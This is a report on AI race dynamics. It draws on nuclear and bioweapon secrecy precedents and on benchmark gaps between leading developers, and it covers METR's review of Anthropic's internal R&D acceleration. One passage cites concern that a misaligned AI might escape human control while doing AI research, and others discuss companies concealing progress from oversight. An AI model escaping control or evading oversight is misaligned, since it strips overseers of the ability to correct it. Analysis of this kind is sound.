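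Some programmes ended without anybody catching them. Sweden and Switzerland pursued the bomb until the late 1960s. According to Switzer, they were held back by disagreement at home over whether a bomb would deter an enemy or increase the danger, rather than by technical trouble or foreign interference. Switzer thinks Narang's theory of why states choose each strategy is less rigorous than it looks, and treats it as a rule of thumb rather than a testable model. The count of ten hiders relies more on Narang's judgement of each case than on the theory.

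Bunk recounts that after India's 1974 nuclear test, the CIA predicted that ten more nations had the potential and the incentives to go nuclear. Only three did: North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. Carlsmith also reasons from ability and incentive when he expects several attempts, but he allows an exception for active resistance. Such resistance helps explain why many nations started nuclear programmes but far fewer built bombs.

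### Five programmes in one war

All five major powers of the Second World War had a bomb programme, which makes the war something of a natural experiment. Ord (2022) compares the programmes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Only the United States built a bomb before the war ended. Britain, which had been ahead on theory, merged its programme with the American one, but the two countries were allies with a common enemy. Germany and Japan lost the war before they got far, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

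The Manhattan Project shows how large a secret programme can be. At its peak in June 1944 it employed a little over 125,000 people, about one in every thousand Americans, and around half a million worked on it at some point. Most of the public learned of it when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, but the Soviet government had known for years. In 1940 it noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals, and inferred that the Americans must be working on a bomb. This was correct, but the missing names didn't show how large the effort was. At that time the whole American effort was a badly run committee with little money, and the major commitment came only in 1942.

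The Soviet Union also learned about the bomb from spies. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the British work on the bomb, at about the same time as American scientists saw it or slightly earlier. By October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on very detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Ord gives the common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The most valuable secret may have been that a bomb was possible, since no government wanted to spend a fortune on something that might not work. The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that it was, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

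Germany started a secret nuclear project early, in April 1939, in its war office, but a few errors stalled it. Its scientists measured graphite wrongly and concluded it could not slow neutrons in a reactor well enough. British scientists made the same mistake, but the Americans told them about it. The Germans never found out, so they depended on heavy water from one plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also arranged the uranium in layers, when the best layout was a lattice of separate pieces. They first tried a lattice in February 1945 and came very close to a working reactor, a few weeks before Allied troops overran them.

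Fear of a German bomb was a key reason for the American and British programmes, yet Ord finds it surprising how little either country spied on the German programme. The Americans made a serious effort to learn its state only after the Normandy landings in 1944, when they rushed agents ahead of the troops. For most of the war, the stalled German programme helped drive a much bigger one, because the bigger one's leaders didn't know that the Germans had stalled. An AI developer that wrongly believed a secret rival was close behind might take similar risks needlessly.

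South Africa was the one hider that succeeded, completing six warheads, but its programme did not stay entirely secret. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a test site in the Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and South Africa called off the test under pressure. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, decided to give up the weapons as the Cold War was ending and his country sought a way out of its isolation. Bunk dates the dismantling to 1989, but that was the year of the decision, and the work continued until 1991. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in 1993, so outsiders got confirmation of both the arsenal and its dismantling at the same time.

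*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concedes that the public would not know of a well-kept secret nuclear programme, but gives reasons to think that few remain unknown. One is that a weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. Another is that a change of leadership can lead a state to reveal an old programme, as happened in South Africa. The first reason probably applies poorly to AI, because a company could profit from a secret research system for years without deterring anyone.

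### A secret programme under a treaty

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for secrecy. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons and came into force in 1975. During those years the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines but worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, its former second-in-command, put the workforce of the whole Soviet programme, including the military part, at around 60,000. That is about half the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet programme ran for much longer and in peacetime.

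Outsiders got their first strong hint of the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but some independent scientists found the meat story plausible. The dispute lasted over a decade, until after the Soviet Union broke up and an American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson was able to investigate in the city. The team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

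After the accident, Western governments had suspicions for about ten years before an insider gave them a reliable account of the scale of the work. He was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek followed him to the West in 1992, and in the same year Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed.

The treaty had no inspection system, and the equipment for growing bacteria looks much the same whether it makes a vaccine or a weapon. Both conditions would make an AI project easier to hide too. But the Soviet state could also control its press and its scientists' travel more tightly than most AI developers could.

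### Three bets on machine intelligence

Governments have also tried to reach machine intelligence on a schedule. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. It cost about 54 billion yen, or around $400 million. The researchers based their work on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. They designed special computers to do this with many processors at once.

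The plan alarmed other governments. In 1983 the American military research agency DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. It tied the research to military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Much of the work relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, along with machine vision and faster parallel computers. Britain's Alvey programme also began in 1983, with £200 million from the government and about £150 million from industry over five years. It paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and how people interact with computers.

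None of the three projects reached machine intelligence. The Japanese project stalled. Its team built working parallel machines, but by 1992 ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that hardly anyone wanted specialised ones, and the ministry gave the software away. New managers at DARPA partly aborted the American project in the late 1980s. They decided that its AI goals were premature, cut back that research and moved money towards high-performance computing. Alvey, the British project, expired at the end of its planned term, and the government declined to pay for a successor on the scale that its supporters wanted.

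The three programmes took different approaches to hardware, applications and how to organise the work, but the AI parts of all three relied heavily on knowledge that people had written down as explicit rules. Training large neural networks on data, the method behind today's systems, was a minor interest at the time.

Additional attempts raise the chance of success less when they are likely to fail for the same reason. If three projects each had an independent 30 per cent chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If success in all three depended only on whether the same assumption was correct, the probability would stay at 30 per cent. Today's leading AI developers share one general method, so a limit that stalled one of them could well stall the others.

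The failures were not final either, since machine intelligence came back by another route. Centrifuges for enriching uranium had also come back after failure. The American, British and Soviet programmes all abandoned them during the Second World War because of practical problems, but small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union later made them work with fairly minor innovations. According to Ord, the result was about 50 times as efficient as the other approaches. He thinks the wartime teams had committed too early to one basic design. An abandoned AI attempt could similarly leave a nearly finished idea for someone else to pick up.

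### How long the followers took

Bostrom expects a single winner, drawing on a table in *Superintelligence* that shows when different countries acquired strategic technologies. Ord adapts that table for the first five nuclear powers. The table below converts Ord's dates into years after the first country to acquire each technology.

| Technology | First holder | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
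| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 4 years | UK, 7 | France, 15 | China, 19 |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1 | UK, 5 | China, 15 | France, 16 |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1 | UK, 9 | China, 12 | France, 26 |

The second country was never more than four years behind the first, while the fifth was always at least 16 years behind. The left side of the table is more relevant to a second attempt, and the right side to how widely a technology spreads.

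The dates in the table are less firm than they appear, because who was ahead, and by how much, depends on the milestone chosen. The Soviet test of 1953 used fusion but got most of its power from fission. The first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955, three years after the American one. Britain bought its missile, Polaris, from the United States rather than developing it. The table puts the Americans first with an intercontinental missile in 1959, but the Soviet Union had carried out the first successful test of one in August 1957.

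Followers also moved at different speeds from the leader. By these dates, the United States took seven years to get from fission to fusion, and China took three. China reached fusion before France, even though France had been four years ahead at fission.

A four-year lag might leave no room for a second AI attempt, because it is far longer than the takeoff of days or months that Bostrom thinks likely. But the figure doesn't transfer directly to AI, because building the plants took years. It may be fairer to compare the lag with the length of the American effort, which took six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb. The Soviet lag was about 60 per cent of that period, and the Soviet programme was under way well before the American one finished.

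The United States then had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union by force. The model of the polarity problem assumes that a leader would attack if it could. In this case, the one clear historical example of such a lead, the United States held back, although it had few bombs at first and would also have had to fight a vast Soviet army.

### How often progress jumps

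A follower's lag does more damage if the technology arrives in a leap. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, looked for leaps in the history of technology. It measured each one by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the performance of chess programs. Ten events clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports 63 events that produced a jump of some kind, but for most of them the earlier trend was too unclear to be sure.

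About a third of the trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps. A trend averaged one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps made up 14 per cent of all the progress. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain a jump. Neither of the two trends related to AI had a substantial jump. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the current boom, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend.

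Nuclear weapons are among the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Grace lists possible reasons for the jump, including a newly discovered source of energy, a huge investment and a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass to work. There was no clear jump in explosive power per unit of cost. A jump in a technology makes a dominant first holder more likely, but it isn't enough on its own to produce one. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, as the table of lags shows.

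Two of the other cases look more like the rival view of an intelligence explosion. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for about a month in 1858 and then failed. The second working cable came eight years later, and a lack of support caused most of the delay. Other attempts failed both before and after the 1858 success, although the arrival of instant communication with Europe is now remembered as a single event. The businessman Cyrus West Field seems to have led every attempt.

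The *Great Eastern*, which laid the second cable, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Before it, the size of British warships had been growing towards a vertical asymptote in the late 1860s, following the same shape of curve as Ord's equation when *r* is above 1. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for around forty years. Grace is unsure what to make of this. In this case, at least, the builders followed a steep growth trend and then hit limits that the trend didn't include, such as too few passengers and no dry dock large enough for repairs.

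AI Impacts writes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that no argument has convinced it that a large jump is more likely around AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the board, than the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies would suggest. It wrote that before finishing the investigation, and Grace later found large jumps more common than she had thought. Both that page and Grace's later one treat the question as open.

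### How far the comparison holds

The historical record undercounts secret programmes that failed quietly, because they leave little trace, while those that succeed usually become known eventually. If five more states had secretly tried to build the bomb and given up unnoticed, the success rate among states that hid their programmes would fall from one in ten to one in fifteen. The claim that most such states get caught would also be weaker, because it is based on cases that somebody found. The missing cases would raise the number of separate and abandoned programmes, so the record is biased against the rival view, though nobody can say by how much. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* adds that states have reasons to spread false information about their own programmes and those of others.

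Software is also far easier to copy than enriched uranium. All the scientific work on the Manhattan Project made up only 8 per cent of its cost, while building plants took about two thirds. A spy who stole every result would still have had to build the factories, although Ord points out that good scientists were scarcer than their share of the budget would imply. Someone who steals a trained model needs only compute to continue its development, so a data centre is now the closer parallel to the enrichment plant. Lags between AI projects could therefore be much shorter than four years for a well-equipped follower, but still very long for a poorly equipped one.

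AI Impacts doubts that easy copying would itself cause a leap. A better audio player can spread to every computer at once, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse and equally widespread. The same would hold for AI if each new system were only slightly better than the last. A secret project weakens this argument a little, because its system could be several generations ahead of anything released publicly.

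The largest difference is that no earlier technology improved itself without people doing most of the work. An atomic bomb did not speed up the design of the next one, so the American lead didn't grow just because the Americans had got there first. Machine tools make machine tools, and engineers use computers to design better computers, but people still limited the pace. AI Impacts replies that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast or far enough to dominate the world, so expecting this one to do so requires a special reason. It would find the argument stronger if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth. The growth models described earlier do so only if the return on research is high enough. In that case, a follower could lose as much ground in weeks as the Soviet Union made up in four years.

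## How far apart the leading AI developers are

The gaps between today's AI developers are far shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. By public measures, the leading American companies are weeks or a few months apart, and the best Chinese models are roughly four to seven months behind them. These figures cover models that developers have released or let outsiders test. The gaps between models that companies keep private could be larger.

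### How to measure a lead

Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Cunningham and colleagues used its Epoch Capabilities Index as their scale for estimating the strength of the feedback loop. No single test can track the field for long, because the best models soon get nearly every question right, so the index combines more than 50 tests, called benchmarks. It does this by adapting item response theory, a method used in education to compare students who sat different exams.

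*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

*score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. With an illustrative *α* of 0.2, a model three points more capable gets 65 per cent and one eight points more capable gets 83 per cent.

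Epoch chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores together. A model doesn't need a score on every test, as long as it shares enough tests with other models. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

The formula is hard to apply to the best models, which are the ones that matter for measuring a lead. It never gives exactly 100 per cent, so anyone fitting it to a perfect score has to replace that score with a slightly lower one. Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that the choice of replacement score affects the new version of the index.

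Which developer leads also depends on the field. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it scored 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra's lead came partly from a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Automating AI research takes a great deal of software engineering, so the company with the highest overall score may not be the best placed to attempt an intelligence explosion.

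### Seventeen leading models, but mostly one company

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, so some of these changes may not be real.

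The seven-week figure can make the developers look more evenly matched than they were, because it counts models and a company often beats its own record. Epoch AI lists 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, of which OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. Going by release dates, OpenAI held first place for stretches of 200, 216 and 180 days, interrupted by Google for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days late that year. OpenAI therefore led for most of the period, but its rivals were close enough to pass it occasionally.

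Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ended OpenAI's third run in the lead in June 2026, and was 0.8 points ahead in the index's September data. An earlier edition of the index put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead instead, so it is unclear which of the two models was more capable.

The table below shows each developer's best model in the September data. The last column shows how long before that model's release another model first scored at least as high. These lags use Epoch's central estimates. Most scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, which is equivalent to about two months of progress.

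| Developer | Best model by mid-August 2026 | Score | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.2 |
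| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.0 |

In August, two developers led a crowded second group by about five months, and within that group a developer's country made little difference. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 level at 169, with Google's new Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, so Google was about eleven weeks behind. It had closed most of its gap in two months, though its August entry was from its line of smaller, cheaper models and probably understated what it could do.

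On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on an index of AI models. The previous record was 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), so the new lead was about four months. It is unclear whether Anthropic kept it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists those two models at the top of the index. On a rival index from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

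Jumps of this size have not produced lasting leads so far. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 each beat the previous record by six points or more in late 2024, and Google overtook o1 within four months. This happened before AI did much of the research at any of these companies, so it is weak evidence about what would happen once a feedback loop was running.

Epoch's new method helps to separate real leads from noise by allowing direct comparisons between models (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, which has the same rounded score, and a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which scores three points lower. A three-point gap can therefore be firm evidence that one model is more capable than another even when the range for each score is wide, probably because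 both models took many of the same tests.

### Open models and the gap with China

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a project could get as far as the best of these without building its own. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and counted back to the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in their earlier analysis of 2023 to October 2025.

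The test was generous to the open models, counting one as having caught up with a closed model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the simulated datasets that Edwards and Emberson made by resampling the benchmark results. When they required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The gap in capability averaged eight points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the six-month figure seems the better guide to how far an open-weight project would have to catch up.

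The actual gap may be longer than six months. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. They add that leading closed developers don't always release their best models, for safety, business or competitive reasons.

On cybersecurity tests, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed leaders in October. That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's models of March and April, while the closed leaders had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The scores measure what a model can do on standard tasks with standard software around it, not what a determined team could get out of it.

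A model half a year behind the leaders can still be very capable. Bogaart and colleagues report that in Epoch's offline experiments, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human input, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. It failed against Chrome. Similarly, a follower doesn't have to match the leader before attempting an intelligence explosion. Its AI only has to be good enough to take over most of the follower's research.

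Epoch AI found that every model that led the index from 2023 onwards was American. Its analysis includes models up to at least December 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The lags in the table for Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, between four and a half and just over six months, are at the short end of that range.

The two countries are much further apart in compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If the pace of progress rose with the square root of compute, as in the earlier illustration of a thief with fewer chips, this sevenfold advantage would make American progress about 2.7 times as fast, and the gap should be growing steadily. The index doesn't show a steadily growing gap. Chinese developers may be keeping up partly because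 they can study American products and published research, in which case their lag would grow if the leading companies stopped releasing either. Their scores may also overstate their models' abilities, for the reason Edwards and Emberson give.

National totals don't show how much compute each company controls, and a data centre's location is an imperfect guide to who uses it because companies can rent chips abroad. Companies' shares can also change quickly. The amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about two and a half a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 60 per cent of all capacity is less than a year old, so a company that buys heavily for one year could overtake a rival that started with far more chips.

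### Whether any attempt has begun

An attempt requires AI to do most of a project's AI research, and the figures companies published in September 2026 were still below that level. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. A straight line through those two figures would pass 50 per cent in about February 2027, though two points are too few for a reliable forecast.

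OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Such a system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

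Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's output has clearly sped up to match. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that research steps have to happen one after another, and that AI does its 26 per cent of them instantly while the other 74 per cent take as long as before. The whole project would then run only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people need to check AI's work and AI may take over the easiest tasks first. The share of work that AI leads is therefore an early sign of an attempt, but the pace of progress is a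 better test of whether the loop is self-reinforcing.

Outside tests also suggest that AI still lacks some of the skills research requires. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. Each model had one try per task and about the same background information as a new employee. According to Mantell and Stewart, the models did best on coding and data analysis and fell short in designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. Hong reports the same result for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch's work is research about AI, including graphics and short reports, so a model might fail at these tasks and still be very useful for training other models.

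If a company's attempt at an intelligence explosion were succeeding, its released models' scores should eventually rise faster than the trend. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the previous type of model. That speedup came with reasoning models, so it doesn't show that AI had taken over the research.

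Fable 5.2's score of 174 could be the first sign of a departure from Epoch's trend. The trend pointed to about 168 for mid-November, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record, so the score is at the very top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but they stress that the score is a single data point. The comparison with the older trend is also slightly uncertain, because the change of method in the same month moved scores by about one point on average.

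Outsiders who wait for released models to depart from the trend would be slow to detect an attempt. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published in late November how its models' perplexity in pretraining had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed the figure as a way of pacing progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. If several companies published comparable figures, outsiders could see a gap open during training, before it reached any product.

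On this evidence, probably no attempt at an intelligence explosion had begun by September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards one, and their public models were only a few months apart, which suggests they could start within a few months of each other. If the first company's lead grew quickly enough, the second might not have time to make its own attempt. The companies' automation figures don't show which is ahead, because each company rates itself and uses a different definition.

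### How alike the projects are

The leading developers build their systems in much the same way, and new methods spread quickly among them. OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024 and kept most of the details private. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one 130 days later, Google released another the next day, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. In its trend analysis, Epoch AI treats every model released after that month as a reasoning model.

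The leading developers also share people and hardware. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers regularly move between the big companies, taking what they know with them. Most developers train on Nvidia's chips, and Google rents its own chips to competitors. These are reasons to doubt that separate attempts would use very different technology.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that most advanced AI systems would be much alike. Training a system costs far more than running it, so its owner would run many copies rather than train many different systems. Other developers would want to copy the approach that worked, since trying something new is riskier. The systems' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended, would therefore tend to succeed or fail together.

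The spread of reasoning models supports the step about copying more strongly than the conclusion about alignment, because two companies can use the same general method and still train very different behaviour into their models. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a separate document on how their models should behave. A small difference in the last part of training, which shapes this behaviour, could matter a great deal if the models later did most of the work of training their successors.

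Similar systems can also serve opposed owners. For example, two copies of one model could work for rival governments. Hubinger's argument is about the systems, but incompatibility also depends on who controls them and which rules those people accept.

Two AI companies could merge their projects more easily by training a common successor than by combining their existing models. Engineers couldn't usefully average the numbers inside Claude and GPT-6, because a given number in one model has no counterpart in the other. But the companies could pool their staff, data and chips, and their shared methods would make training a successor fairly straightforward. Ownership, competition law and trust would be harder obstacles. Agreeing on common rules would require even less integration. PYMNTS notes that Anthropic and Google both cite the Artificial Analysis index, so the companies already accept some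 of the same measurements.

The differences in security are harder to reconcile. OpenAI lets only approved security customers use its GPT-6 Cyber model, while Z.ai publishes its models for anyone to download. A rule requiring developers to monitor how people use a model, or to switch it off in an emergency, could work for OpenAI but not for the models Z.ai has already published, because Z.ai can't control the copies people have downloaded.

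American regulators can require the same inspections of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they can't inspect Moonshot or DeepSeek in China, and Chinese regulators can't inspect the American companies. Even if an American attempt and a Chinese one used nearly identical methods, they would have no common oversight unless the two governments agreed on rules and a way to check compliance.

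## How much of an intelligence explosion could be kept secret

A developer can hide its work to different degrees. In the mildest case, it has an unreleased model, so outsiders know about the company and its aims but only its staff can use its newest AI. It can also hide its rate of progress, so outsiders are unsure how much its AI is speeding up its research. In the extreme case, outsiders don't know the project exists. Companies routinely have unreleased models, and in 2026 one company's progress turned out to be faster than its released models suggested. No previously unknown AI project has come to light, but that doesn't rule out a well-hidden one.

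### Models that only insiders could use

Some delay between training a model and releasing it is unavoidable, because the developer has to test it. The best recent evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they saw test scores for three internal models that outperformed any model the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the models' codenames and the months their training ended.

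| Model | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training ended in July 2026 | Still unreleased on 5 November | At least three months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training ended in August or September | Still unreleased on 5 November | At least one month |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training ended in September or October | Still unreleased on 5 November | At least a week |
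| Anthropic's "Unreleased 2022" | 2022 | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 | About four years |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Staff gained access in late July 2026 (a guess) | Launched on 3 September | About six weeks |

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, may have been one of the three recent models, but the codenames don't show which. The end of training is also only a rough guide to when staff began using a model, because tests can delay internal use and a developer can use an early version before training finishes.

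The date for Astra comes from the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who based it on a chart of OpenAI's daily spending on AI per researcher. That spending rose from around $150 in July to roughly $600 by late August, and his best guess was that staff had gained access to what became Astra in late July. He may be wrong, but his guess shows how publishing one internal figure can reveal something a company hasn't announced.

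These delays are as long as the publicly visible gaps between the leading American developers. A company that looks two months behind could be ahead if it has held back its best model for three months. Outsiders who rank the developers by their released models may therefore be wrong about who would start an attempt first.

The same delay also hides more when progress is faster. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, holding a model back for three months hides 3.5 points of progress. At ten times that pace, it would hide 35 points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Progress that looks smooth inside the company could then look like a series of jumps to everyone else.

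Researchers who studied the governance of internal deployment in 2025 were most concerned that a misaligned AI might escape human control while doing AI research, or that a company might gather great power without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders seldom see companies' internal AI research in any detail. In the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) called an October report "a rare look" at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards self-improving AI.

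### A speed-up that outsiders underestimated

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code in May 2026. But that figure doesn't measure how fast the research is going, and the company was less forthcoming about that.

In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". It also wrote a private version and let METR read it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this figure more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

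A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

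The difference between "not yet 2" and 1.97 is tiny, and Anthropic was hardly hiding an intelligence explosion. It also gave METR the figures that allowed others to criticise it. Still, the public could not know how close the company was to its own threshold.

In its own estimate, published on 5 November, METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

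Those unreleased models also change the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a single jump, at its Mythos model, and otherwise unchanged progress. The internal models rule out that interpretation. A company can therefore make its progress look slower than it is, without publishing any false numbers, by withholding data on its newest models.

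The estimate itself is uncertain. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI but is very unsure of that share. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, and few contributions were fully autonomous. Anthropic's research had therefore probably accelerated without yet amounting to an attempt at an intelligence explosion.

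Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and publishing them might show others how to go faster. He also said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

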